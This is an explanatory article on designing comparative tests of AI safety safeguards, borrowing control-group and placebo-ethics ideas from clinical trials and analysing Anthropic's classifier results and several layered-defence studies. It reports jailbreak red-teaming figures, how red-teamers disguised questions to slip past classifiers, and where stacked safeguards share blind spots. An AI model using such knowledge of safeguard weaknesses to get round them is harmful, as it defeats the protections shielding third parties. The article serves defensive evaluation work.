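# Testing new AI safety measures when an effective safeguard is already in use

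## Testing a new safeguard when one already works

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm or helping a user cause it. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use several at once. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run classifiers, separate programs that block requests and answers that look dangerous. Some also monitor accounts for misuse or limit who can use the most capable versions.

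The first test of a safeguard is simple in principle. The developer attacks the system with the safeguard switched on and again with it switched off, and counts the successful attacks. Testing gets harder once an effective safeguard is in use. The next proposal is likely to be a replacement that costs less or gets in users' way less often, or an extra layer. Nearly any serious safeguard beats no protection, so that result is no reason to switch. The developer needs to know how the new safeguard (the candidate) performs beside the one now in use (the incumbent). Switching off a working safeguard may also cause harm if the test involves real traffic. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a new drug for a disease that already has an effective treatment, and most of the methods for dealing with it come from their trials.

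Developers have good reasons to want replacements. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes the trade-offs. A general-purpose language model instructed to act as a classifier is easy to set up, but checking each message takes computing time and delays the answer. A classifier trained for the job takes longer to build but needs less computing to run at scale. A probe, which is a small calculation on numbers the model already produces internally, needs even less, but developers generally have to retrain it for each new model. Detection systems that catch more dangerous requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

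### Anthropic's classifiers and their successor

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published results for two generations of one safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which is designed to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusal training. The team worried most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on the vast majority of questions in a field and so effectively remove the model's safeguards. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, used a language model to generate example conversations from it, and trained two classifiers on the examples. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the model produces it and cuts it off if it looks harmful.

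The team then ran automated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own summary of the work, reports that in a test of 10,000 prompts, 86% of the attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computing needed to serve users by 23.7%.

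Some users face a much larger increase in refusals than the average. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude alone refused 3.6% of real users' conversations about chemistry, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also blocked 26% of a set of very hard but harmless chemistry questions. An earlier prototype refused about 44% of all traffic. In human red teaming, in which people try to break a system so that its developer can learn from it, 183 active participants failed to find a universal jailbreak for that prototype. But a safeguard that refused everything would do even better, so a failure rate (the share of harmful attempts that succeed despite the safeguard) means little without the false-refusal rate (the share of legitimate requests that it blocks).

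The 86% failure rate was measured without the classifiers, but Claude still had its refusal training. The rate also depends on the choice of prompts, and the team had discarded any that failed against a version of the model trained only to be helpful. A random sample of prompts from the human red teaming succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude with refusal training alone, and 0.5% of the time with both classifiers. The team thinks the 14% was likely this low because red-teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the safeguards.

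The comparison was sensible at the time. Sharma and colleagues write that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was most commonly deployed with refusal training and no classifiers, so the "unguarded" model was also the existing practice, and the experiment answered the question Anthropic faced.

A year later, the classifiers had become the baseline for new safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to build a system that was harder to break and needed much less compute. They compared each new design with their own implementation of the older pair of classifiers. They used a model without safeguards only for grading. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it drew answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that such a model would give.

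The first new design used one classifier that read the answer together with the question. It was harder to break but used 50% more compute. The second design screened all traffic with a classifier that needed less compute, then passed about a tenth of it on to a better one. In the final system, a probe did the first screening and passed on about 5.5% of traffic.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
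|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for question and answer | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The apparent size of the improvement depends on the baseline. In its announcement of the new system, Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, comparing the new 0.050% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. The newer paper gives 0.073% for the older pair, and the drop from that figure is a little under a third. Both calculations are correct, but a developer who already runs the older pair at 0.073% should expect the smaller gain.

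The red-teaming figures have a different weakness, which is that the two campaigns differed in more than the safeguard tested. The older pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave participants sample questions with marking schemes. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change of model matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. That argument is reasonable, but it does not cover the changes to the questions and rewards. The results also depend on who the attackers are. No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

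### An invented example

In a simplified, invented example, a developer uses a classifier that reduces the success rate of harmful attempts from 80% to 4%. An engineering team proposes a candidate safeguard that costs a tenth as much to run, and has tuned it to block the same share of legitimate requests as the current classifier. Nobody yet knows the candidate's failure rate.

Out of 1,000 harmful attempts, 800 would succeed with no protection and 40 succeed now. Suppose the candidate would let 100 through. It would look very effective in a test against no protection, since it stops 700 attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But switching to it would mean two and a half times as many successful attempts as today. If the candidate would let only 41 through, most developers would accept that for a tenth of the cost. The decision depends on whether the number is closer to 41 or 100,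 but a test against no protection would make the candidate look successful either way, because both are far below 800.

To be worth having, a new safeguard only has to be about as good as the existing one. Someone has to decide how much worse it can be and still be acceptable.

### The vocabulary of a comparison

In an experiment that compares options, an *arm* is a group of patients, users or test prompts that all get the same option. The *control* is the arm used as the reference. In a drug trial, patients in the control arm may receive a placebo, nothing at all, or the standard treatment. In Anthropic's 2025 evaluation, the control was Claude without classifiers, and in 2026 it was the older pair of classifiers. In the invented example, the natural control is the incumbent.

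*Randomisation* means deciding by lot who or what goes into which arm. It is meant to make the arms alike, apart from chance differences, in everything except the option under test, including things nobody thought to measure. A randomised version of the 2026 comparison would have assigned each red-teamer by lot to the older or the newer system, in the same weeks, with the same model behind the classifiers and the same questions and rewards. A difference in results would then have been hard to attribute to anything but the classifiers or chance. In the automated evaluation of 2025, the team got a similar benefit by trying the same prompts on both versions of Claude.

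Chance affects the results of even a perfectly designed study. A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate that shows how far chance could have moved it. Sharma and colleagues estimated that their participants had spent 4,720 hours on red teaming, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. If the study were repeated many times, about 90% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The lower end is presumably why the paper's title gives the total only as "thousands of hours". The interval accounts only for chance. The estimate is based partly on participants' own reports, and if they tended to exaggerate, the whole interval is too high.

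A larger test estimates a safeguard's failure rate more precisely. If 4 of 100 attempts get past the existing safeguard, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from roughly 2% to 10%. If 40 of 1,000 do, the interval runs from about 3% to a little over 5%.

A *false-positive error* occurs when chance results lead experimenters to report an effect that doesn't exist. By convention, researchers usually design tests so that this happens at most 5% of the time. (Engineers who build classifiers use "false positive" to mean a harmless request that the classifier blocks, so "false refusal" is the better term for that.) The consequences of the error depend on the claim. When the claim is that a candidate is good enough to replace the incumbent, a false positive means putting a worse safeguard into use.

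Luck could account for the final system's lower vulnerability rate in the 2026 red-teaming results. Red-teamers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older system, so the new rate is just over a quarter of the old one. At the older rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and by luck alone the count would be one or zero about 12% of the time. The real chance is higher, because this calculation treats the older rate as exactly known and each query as a separate attempt, although red-teamers send long runs of related queries. The other two new designs also had lower rates than the older pair, which is further evidence of an improvement, but the final system's count does not by itself establish that it is harder to break. The reduction in computation, from 100 to 3.5, is too large for luck to plausibly explain.

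*Power* is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real. Low power causes trouble when people take a failure to find a difference to mean that there is none. Anthropic noted that the 0.38-point rise in refusals was "not statistically significant" in the sample of 5,000 conversations, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it. The rise amounts to about 19 conversations. If it is real, it means 3,800 extra refusals in every million conversations, but a sample of 5,000 is too small to show whether it is.

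The main trap for a developer who hopes to replace a safeguard is counting "no significant difference" as a pass, because running a small test then becomes the easiest way to get a bad candidate approved. For example, if the candidate's true failure rate is 10% and the incumbent's is 4%, a test with 100 attempts in each arm would miss that difference more often than not.

To avoid the trap, the developer has to decide in advance what the test should show. A *superiority* test checks whether the candidate is better than the control. An *equivalence* test checks whether the two differ by less than a set amount in either direction. Drug regulators ask for equivalence when they approve a generic medicine, because a dose that is too strong is as unwelcome as one that is too weak. A *non-inferiority* test checks only that the candidate is not worse by more than a set amount, called the margin,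 which has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. A candidate that let through 1% of attempts when the control let through 4% would easily pass a non-inferiority test given enough data, but it might fail a strict equivalence test because it is too much better than the control.

Sharma and colleagues needed to show superiority because their classifiers added compute and refusals to a model that had run without them. A candidate that uses a tenth of the incumbent's compute needs to show only non-inferiority. The same was arguably true of the 2026 system from Cunningham and colleagues, which used 3.5% of the older system's compute. Its red-teaming results don't settle whether it met that standard. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, and the 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.028 per thousand, nearly 50% above the older system's measured rate of 0.019. Whether a loss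 of that size would have been acceptable depends on the non-inferiority margin, and the paper reports none.

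## What to compare the new safeguard with

ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), a guideline usually called E10, sets out medicine's standard list of comparisons. Drug regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States use ICH, called the International Conference on Harmonisation at the time, to agree on how to test medicines. The European Medicines Agency's page for the guideline, *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*, still presents it as the current version.

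ICH sorts control groups into five types, and each has a rough counterpart in the testing of safeguards.

| Control in a drug trial | What the control group gets | Counterpart for an AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | A dummy treatment that looks like the real one | No safeguard, and the attackers don't know it |
| No treatment | Nothing, and everyone knows it | No safeguard, and the attackers know it |
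| Dose-response | A different dose of the same drug | The same classifier set to block more or less readily |
| Active | Another treatment that works | The incumbent |
| External | Care outside the trial, often years earlier | Results from an earlier red-teaming campaign |

In automated tests, the first two rows are the same unprotected baseline, because a fixed list of test prompts stays the same whatever safeguards are in place. The difference matters with human red-teamers, who may not bother to disguise a question if they know the classifier is off.

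ICH warns that a drug may look weak only because the trial used too low a dose, or hard to tolerate because the dose was too high. Classifier thresholds can distort a comparison in the same way. Most classifiers produce a score and block anything above a threshold the developer picks, so a new classifier can look stronger simply because its threshold is lower. A fair test first sets the thresholds so that both classifiers have the same false refusal rate, or tries each classifier at several thresholds.

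ICH has the least confidence in trials that use external controls. These trials tend to overestimate the new treatment's effect, and ICH would restrict them to cases where the effect is dramatic and the usual course of the disease is highly predictable. Comparing the red-teaming figures for Anthropic's older and newer classifiers also relies on an external control, because the figures come from separate campaigns.

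ICH also separates two purposes of a trial: showing that a treatment works and showing how it compares with another. A placebo trial measures the full size of an effect but can't compare two treatments. A trial that shows superiority to an active control compares the treatments but doesn't measure the full effect of either. A trial with both a placebo and an active control can measure the full effect and compare the treatments.

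### Replacing the incumbent

A comparison with the unprotected baseline shows how many attempts the candidate stops that would otherwise succeed. That is a useful check that a candidate works at all, but the developer has to say exactly what "unprotected" means, because the model may still have its refusal training. (Whether it is acceptable to expose anyone to such a condition is a separate matter.)

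To decide whether to replace the existing safeguard, the developer needs to test the new one against it as an active control. If the rest of the system stays the same, the difference in results between the two safeguards shows how many more or fewer harmful attempts would succeed after the switch.

Research on medical tests is in some ways a closer parallel than research on drugs, because a classifier sorts requests much as a blood test sorts patients. Leeflang and Reitsma (2018), in *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions*, complain that most studies in their field examine one test at a time. Such a study can show that a new test detects 70% of cases, but not whether an existing test detects just as many. In 52 reviews that set out to compare tests, they found that more than two thirds of the included studies covered only one of the tests being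 compared. If different studies examined different patients, a difference in results could be due to the patients rather than the tests.

Their preferred design gives both tests to the same patients and checks both against the same standard. Randomising patients between the tests is a fallback for when doing both would be too burdensome, but it prevents researchers from seeing the cases on which the two tests disagree. Prompts are easier to work with than patients, because a developer can put every prompt on a fixed list through both safeguards and see which ones each misses.

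The choice of test prompts can still bias the result. ICH notes that a trial favours the new drug if many of its patients have already failed to respond to the old one. A set of prompts collected from successful attacks on the existing safeguard is an extreme case of this bias, because the existing safeguard fails on all of them and the new one can only tie or win. Such prompts are unsuitable for deciding whether to replace the existing safeguard, but they are what a developer needs when the plan is to keep it and add something to it.

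### Adding a second layer

In an add-on design, one arm uses the existing safeguard alone and the other uses it together with the new one. The difference between the two arms' results is what the new safeguard would add to the current system. ICH says researchers commonly test cancer, epilepsy and heart-failure drugs this way, with every patient on standard treatment.

Suppose that 1,000 harmful attempts would all succeed without safeguards, and that the existing safeguard lets 40 of them through. A new filter, running alone, stops 900 of the 1,000. That result doesn't show how much the filter would add to the existing safeguard, because the 900 could include all of the 40 or none of them.

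| How the failures overlap | Past the incumbent alone | Past the new filter alone | Past both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter stops everything the incumbent misses | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| The failures are independent | 40 | 100 | 4 |
| The filter misses everything the incumbent misses | 40 | 100 | 40 |

Independence means that the filter misses a tenth of any group of attempts, including the 40. The totals for each safeguard alone are the same in all three rows, so separate tests that yield only those totals can't show which row is true. In the last row, the filter stops 90% of attacks on its own but adds no protection to the existing safeguard.

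Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If two safeguards face the same input and have failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of attempts that get past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. With failure rates of 4% and 10%, the first term is 0.4%, or 4 attempts in 1,000. The square root is about 5.9%, so even a correlation of 0.1 raises the total from 4 to about 10, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to about 22. The highest correlation possible here is about 0.61, which gives the full 40.

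ICH expects an add-on drug to help only when it works by a different mechanism from the standard treatment, although it allows exceptions, such as combinations of related AIDS drugs that delay resistance. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a similar pattern in safeguards for AI agents, models that can run commands and use other software. Yang tested 174 fixed text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a safeguard should block. Two judges that each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions together missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent. The rules missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules and one of these judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

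How well a layer performed on its own was a poor guide to what it would add to the others. Yang added extra rules for cloud services, which cut the share of dangerous actions that the rule set missed from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when the rule set was combined with any three of the judges, the extra rules caught no additional dangerous actions. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions on its own, yet it caught two or three that all three judges had missed.

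These results don't prove that rules and judges fail independently. Yang tested for that formally but had too little data to establish it. The actions were also a fixed set, whereas an attacker who knows the rules can write a command that none of them matches. The rules missed 53% of a set of actions outside the field they were written for.

Yang's scoring also shows why the developer has to define a failure before comparing safeguards. The judges could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a human for review. When review counted as a catch, adding one particular judge to the other three raised the number of dangerous actions caught by 21. Eight of those were referrals to a human, so the increase is 13 if no human is available to review them.

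An add-on test also has to count false refusals. If a system blocks whatever either layer flags, and each layer alone refuses 10 in 1,000 legitimate requests, the two together refuse between 10 and 20, with fewer refusals the more their mistakes overlap. A developer can estimate the extra refusals on real traffic by shadow running, in which the candidate records its verdicts but doesn't act on them.

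Two layers can also be combined by having the new one decide which cases reach the existing one. *Targeted test evaluation*, a framework for studies of medical tests, calls this a triage test and distinguishes it from an add-on test. The probe in Anthropic's final system has a triage role, since it decides which traffic gets a closer look. The distinction affects how many attempts succeed. *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, on studies of diagnostic tests, describes an "OR" rule, under which one positive test is enough, and an "AND" rule, under which every test has to be positive. If the incumbent and the new filter both had to flag an attempt before the system blocked it, an attempt would succeed by getting past either one. Between 100 and 140 of the 1,000 would succeed, and 136 if the failures were independent. That is worse than the incumbent alone, but the system would also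 refuse fewer legitimate requests. A developer has to test the combination under the rule it will use in service.

### Testing every combination

A two-by-two factorial design has four arms: neither safeguard, the incumbent alone, the candidate alone, and both. Comparing the two single-safeguard arms shows the effect of replacing the incumbent with the candidate. Comparing both with the incumbent alone shows the effect of adding the candidate, and comparing both with the candidate alone shows what would happen if the developer later dropped the incumbent. ICH cites a heart-attack trial of this kind, which showed that aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase each reduced deaths and that their benefits were additive.

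The benefits of safeguards rarely add up that simply when one of them already stops nearly everything. In the independent case above, the new filter stops 900 attempts when used alone, but only 36 more when added to the existing safeguard. In both cases, it stops 90% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. A developer deciding whether to pay for the filter should base the decision on the 36 additional attempts it would stop.

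The arm with neither safeguard affects how the other three should be read, even if the developer will never deploy such a system. Suppose that only 200 of the 1,000 attempts would have succeeded with no safeguards, because the model refused the rest or gave useless answers. If the incumbent alone still lets 40 through and the filter alone lets 100 through, they miss 20% and 50% of the attempts that could do harm. If their failures were independent, 20 attempts would get past both. A developer who calculated the miss rates from all 1,000 attempts would expect only 4, and after seeing 20 would wrongly conclude that the two safeguards shared a weakness.

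Alotaibi and Ahmed met an extreme version of this problem. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, using the same 800 attack prompts for each. Two of the safeguards blocked none of the prompts and returned the model's own answers, so their failures looked perfectly correlated (a correlation of 1). The results without any safeguard made this obvious, and they recommend including that condition whenever anyone scores several safeguards on the same prompts.

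The disadvantage of a factorial design is its size. Three layers have eight combinations and seven have 128, so developers with many layers usually have to test only the combinations they might deploy.

### Three arms

A three-arm design compares the new safeguard, the existing one and no safeguard, but does not test the two safeguards together. It suits a developer who wants to replace the existing safeguard rather than run both.

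The third arm supplies something that a direct comparison lacks. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, point out that a non-inferiority trial doesn't measure the old drug's own benefit unless it includes a placebo or untreated group. Otherwise the researchers have to take that benefit from earlier trials. If 4% of attempts succeed against the candidate and 4% against the incumbent, the two may be equally good, or the attacks may have been feeble. An unprotected success rate of 80% would support the first explanation and a rate of 5% the second. (Researchers call a trial's ability to tell effective treatments from less effective ones its assay sensitivity.)

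The arms can differ in size. ICH suggests making the placebo group smaller than the others, which gives a more precise comparison of the two drugs and leaves fewer patients on placebo. In a test of safeguards, a few hundred prompts against the unprotected model may be enough to show that the attacks work, while comparing the candidate with the incumbent takes thousands.

The same design can test several candidates, each in its own arm. If the developer tests five, the best score is probably partly luck, so the developer should retest the top-scoring candidate on fresh prompts before relying on its score.

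### Taking a layer away

Developers also need to know whether they can drop a layer that costs money or annoys users. They can test this with a withdrawal design, which removes one layer from the full working stack. Engineers call this ablation. The medical counterpart is the randomised withdrawal trial, in which patients already taking a drug are randomly assigned to continue it or switch to placebo.

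*SAFESHIELD* (2026), a paper on a safety system for small language models, reports results for 400 harmful prompts. With every stage running, one attack succeeded (0.25%). Without the check on incoming requests, 6.75% succeeded, and without the checks on both requests and answers, 16.5% did. Adding the input check to a system that already had the output check therefore lowered the success rate by 6.5 percentage points. A developer who wanted to avoid running the output check would need a fourth result, for the system with the input check but not the output check, which can't be worked out from these three.

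The order in which safeguards are added also affects how much each one appears to contribute. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes guards for an AI system that searches the web and writes reports. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, the share of attacks that the system withstood rose from 32.4% with no guards to 45.1% with a guard on the input, 48.4% with a second guard on the research plan, and 53.7% with the full set. The paper concludes that most of the gain comes from the input guard. But that guard was added first, so its measured gain includes any attacks it stopped that a later guard would also have stopped.

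Removing one layer at a time has the opposite bias. If two filters stop exactly the same attacks, removing either one changes nothing, so a careless reader would conclude that both are useless, but removing both would leave the system open to those attacks. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* suggests that when the results of two medical tests are strongly correlated, it may be possible to leave one of them out. A developer who drops a safeguard for this reason should drop only one at a time, and has to test the remaining layers again after each removal.

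*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) plans such tests on a system that lets AI agents act in business software. Testers would switch off one safety layer at a time to answer a specific question, such as how much the permission filter reduces proposals for unauthorised actions. Each condition uses only the scenarios relevant to the missing layer, which saves work but could miss effects elsewhere in the system. One layer is built so deeply into the software that testers can't switch it off. The paper leaves the full set of removals for future work.

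ICH warns of two distortions in withdrawal trials, and both have plausible counterparts in tests that remove a safeguard layer. Stopping a drug suddenly can make a disease flare up, which exaggerates how much good the drug was doing. Removing a layer could likewise break others that depend on it, such as a second classifier trained only on traffic that the first had flagged. Withdrawal trials also often enroll patients who did well on the drug, so the measured benefit may be larger than it would be in patients generally. Testing a layer on prompts it is already known to block would overstate its benefit in the same way.

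ICH describes a replacement study that combines addition and withdrawal. Researchers randomly assign patients to receive the new drug or a placebo on top of their usual treatment, then gradually withdraw the usual treatment. A developer could do the same by running both safeguards together, then switching off the existing one in some test conditions. This order shows what the new safeguard adds before anyone relies on it alone. ICH tends to prefer an add-on study when the standard drug saves lives and there is no strong reason to expect the new one to match it.

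### Testing layers singly and in combination

The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both individually and in combination. Tests of a single safeguard, such as how many jailbreaks a classifier detects, find problems earlier and show which component to fix. Tests of the combination give a clearer picture of how the system will behave in use, and they can expose weaknesses in how components interact, even when each works properly alone. The Forum lists several groups that could do this testing, including internal teams, outside red-teamers and members of the public paid for each flaw they report, and notes that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have. It doesn't say which configurations to compare. A developer could follow all of this advice and still not know what a new layer adds, because attacking the full stack measures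 the failure rate with that layer in place but not the rate without it.

The Forum also describes early attempts to estimate the remaining risk by modelling how far a set of safeguards reduces risk from an "unmitigated baseline". Such a model may have to combine results from layers that testers examined separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed checked how well combining them works. They distinguish three things that people tend to confuse: whether the same harmful requests can succeed against each safeguard when the attacker rewords them for each one, whether two safeguards miss the same prompt, and how often an attacker beats the assembled system. Only the last is the developer's actual exposure, and it can't be calculated from the other two.

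Based on separate tests of six safeguards, attackers were predicted to succeed on 47% of harmful requests against the full stack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the stack, they succeeded on 57%. The best single layer had let through 65%, so stacking helped, but by less than half as much as predicted. The same method predicted a false refusal rate of 60%, but the measured rate was 83%. None of the four pairs of safeguards they tested did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair alone.

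Luck probably explains part of the gap. The attack method uses random search, and two runs against the same unprotected model often succeeded on different requests. The prediction counted a request as vulnerable only if separate searches had beaten all six safeguards, so one unlucky search was enough to make the stack look safer than it was. The experiment used small, old models and mostly weak safeguards, so its percentages are a poor guide to current commercial systems, but the same bias could occur in any stack whose layers are attacked separately with this kind of method.

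### Matching the design to the decision

| Decision | Arms to compare | Question answered | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the incumbent | Candidate alone; incumbent alone | How many more or fewer attempts would succeed after the switch? | How much either one protects, unless there is a third arm with no safeguard |
| Add a layer | Incumbent; incumbent plus candidate | How many of today's successful attempts would the new layer stop, and how many more legitimate requests would it block? | Whether the candidate could do the job alone |
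| Remove a layer | Full stack; full stack without that layer | How many more attempts would succeed if this layer went and the others stayed? | Whether a second layer could go as well |
| Choose among several candidates | Each candidate in its intended role; the incumbent; no safeguard if possible | Which candidate does best on the same attacks at the same false-refusal rate? | How much of the winner's lead is luck, until a fresh test |
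| Choose between replacing and adding | Neither; incumbent; candidate; both | What does each safeguard contribute with and without the other? | How other layers in the stack would change the result |

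## When an unprotected comparison group is acceptable

Some of the designs in the previous section include an arm with no safeguard. Whether a developer may run that arm depends on who could get hurt. Medical researchers have argued for decades about the closest equivalent, which is giving some patients a placebo when an effective treatment exists.

### The rule on placebos

The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 as a statement of ethical principles for research on people. The WMA has revised it many times, and its rule on placebos has at times been stricter than it is now. The 1975 version, quoted in *Ethical principles and placebo-controlled trials*, entitled every patient in a study, "including those of a control group", to the best proven treatment. According to the WMA's *Background information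 on the Declaration of Helsinki*, the 2000 revision supported placebos only where no proven treatment existed. After critics objected, the WMA added a note in 2002 that widened the exceptions. Under that note, as summarised in *Ethical and Scientific Perspectives of Placebo-controlled Trials in Schizophrenia*, a placebo could be ethical despite a proven treatment if the trial needed a placebo to show that the new drug works.

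The 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one, with two exceptions. A placebo is acceptable if no proven treatment exists, or if there are both compelling scientific reasons for using one and no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm to participants who go without the best treatment.

The 2024 revision also extended the exception from treatments "less effective than" the best one to any treatment "other than" the best one, because side effects can make a treatment inferior too. False refusals can make a safeguard inferior in the same way.

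The epidemiologists Kenneth Rothman and Karin Michels argued in 1994 that a placebo is wrong wherever an effective treatment exists, and that doctors need to know how the new drug compares with the old one. Robert Temple and Susan Ellenberg of the US Food and Drug Administration defended placebos in 2000 for cases where patients know what they are agreeing to and going without treatment does them no lasting harm. They also argued that a trial that finds two drugs equally good may not show that either of them works. *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials and the Implications for Studying Analgesia* describes a similar defence, which accepts a placebo whenever it causes a well-informed participant no irreversible damage or considerable suffering.

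Neither side would give a placebo to someone with a curable infection that is otherwise fatal. They disagree about milder conditions, and about how far a patient's consent can justify withholding treatment.

### Equipoise

Another approach starts from equipoise, which means real uncertainty among experts about which of the compared options is better. *Equipoise* (London, 2020) traces the idea to Charles Fried, a law professor who introduced the term to research ethics in 1974. Fried applied the test to the individual doctor, who could enter a patient in a trial only if the doctor expected every option to be equally good for that patient.

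London, a philosopher, argues that this standard doesn't work. Doctors rarely judge two treatments exactly equal, and early results would usually make one look better and force the trial to stop. The standard also favours the least useful trials, since doctors are most confident that two treatments are equal when good evidence already shows it.

In 1987, Benjamin Freedman proposed looking for uncertainty in the medical community rather than in individual doctors. If some experts firmly prefer treatment A and others firmly prefer B, the profession doesn't know which is better, even though no individual doctor is undecided. Forbidding a trial wouldn't protect patients, because they would still get A or B depending on which doctor they saw.

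London extends the idea beyond medicine. Economists and psychologists also run experiments on people, and he sees no reason to accept a risk from one profession but not the same risk from another. His version is therefore easier to apply to an AI company. It starts from people's basic interests, roughly the abilities and freedoms a person needs to pursue any plan of life. When those are under threat, every participant has to receive an option that at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend for that person.

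On this view, a placebo is acceptable in a trial of a baldness treatment, even though effective treatments exist. When basic interests are at stake and experts agree that a placebo is inferior, London allows it only if no other feasible design could answer the question. The risk must also be no greater than society accepts for people such as volunteer firefighters, who take risks for the common good.

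In the invented example from the first section, 80% of harmful attempts succeed without protection and 4% succeed against the incumbent. If the attempts concern chemical weapons, no serious expert would recommend switching the incumbent off, so there is no equipoise between the incumbent and no safeguard. There may be equipoise between the incumbent and the candidate if some well-informed engineers expect the candidate to work as well.

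Equipoise can also exist between a safeguard and no safeguard when the harm the safeguard prevents is slight. Experts might reasonably disagree about whether a filter for swear words does more good than harm, and a developer could switch it off for some users to find out.

### A placebo that withholds nothing

Stephen Senn, a statistician, thinks the debate gives too much weight to the word "placebo". He sees the ethical problem as withholding an effective treatment, which many placebo trials don't do. In a trial of the HIV drug nevirapine, published in 1996, every patient received the two standard drugs, plus either nevirapine or a placebo that looked like it. The control group therefore got everything its members would have got outside the trial.

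Suppose the researchers had compared nevirapine alone with the two standard drugs. That trial would have had an active control, and nobody would have been on a placebo alone. But everyone in the nevirapine group would have gone without two drugs that were known to work.

Senn's test compares each arm with the care people would get outside the trial. This can give a different answer from asking whether experts are undecided between the arms. Suppose a developer wants to choose between two cheap classifiers, and everyone expects both to be weaker than the current safeguard. Experts may not know which of the two is better, but a live trial of them would leave the public less protected than before. London's version of equipoise also forbids that trial, because it excludes any option that all experts consider inferior to an available alternative.

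An add-on test on live traffic is the equivalent of the nevirapine trial. The existing safeguard stays on for all traffic, while the new one blocks requests in one half and runs in shadow mode, without blocking anything, in the other. Nobody loses protection, though users in the first half may see more false refusals, which are usually a nuisance rather than a danger. A live test of a replacement is harder to justify, even though it has no unprotected arm, because it replaces the existing safeguard with a less proven one for part of the traffic.

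### The argument against an unprotected arm

The case against switching a safeguard off for a test has five premises:

1. With the safeguard off, more harmful attempts succeed.
2. In the planned test, some of those successes could seriously harm people.
3. The people at risk have not agreed to it.
4. Another test could answer the developer's question without putting them at risk.
5. It is wrong to put people at risk of serious harm without their agreement when another test would do.

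If all five premises are true, the developer should not run the test. The moral premise at the end is less strict than the Declaration of Helsinki's standard, which would rule out an added risk of serious harm even when no other test would work.

The premise about agreement works differently here than in medicine. In most drug trials, the patient who takes the placebo is also the person who may get sicker, so that person's consent counts for a lot. In a test of a safeguard, the person in the unprotected arm is whoever sends the request. An attacker would gladly consent to having the classifier switched off. The people who might get hurt are third parties, and the developer can't ask them because nobody knows in advance who they are. (Trials in infectious disease come closer, since an untreated participant may infect others.)

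The table applies the three premises that vary from test to test. The first premise is true in every row if the safeguard works.

| Test with the safeguard off | Could it seriously harm people? | Have they not agreed? | Would another test do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored prompts, run offline | Only if dangerous answers leak | True of outsiders | Rarely, and this is usually the safer substitute |
| Agent in a sealed simulation | Only if the agent can get out | True of outsiders | Often, with tighter limits on what the agent can reach |
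| Paid volunteers on harmless tasks | Very little, if the tasks are well chosen | Volunteers have agreed, outsiders have not | Not if the question is what people can do with the model |
| Live users | Yes, where misuse is dangerous | True of nearly everyone at risk | Usually |

### Stored prompts

Anthropic's 2025 test of automated jailbreaks without the classifiers belongs in the first row because the attackers were programs, so no answers went to anyone planning to poison people.

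The remaining risk comes from the answers, because accurate instructions for making a weapon are as dangerous in a results file as in a chat window. A developer can delete the answers and keep only the scores, and can limit who has access while the test runs. The developer can also train a test version of the classifier to block a harmless subject, then measure how often attackers get past it. That removes the danger, but the developer has to argue that the results carry over to the dangerous subject.

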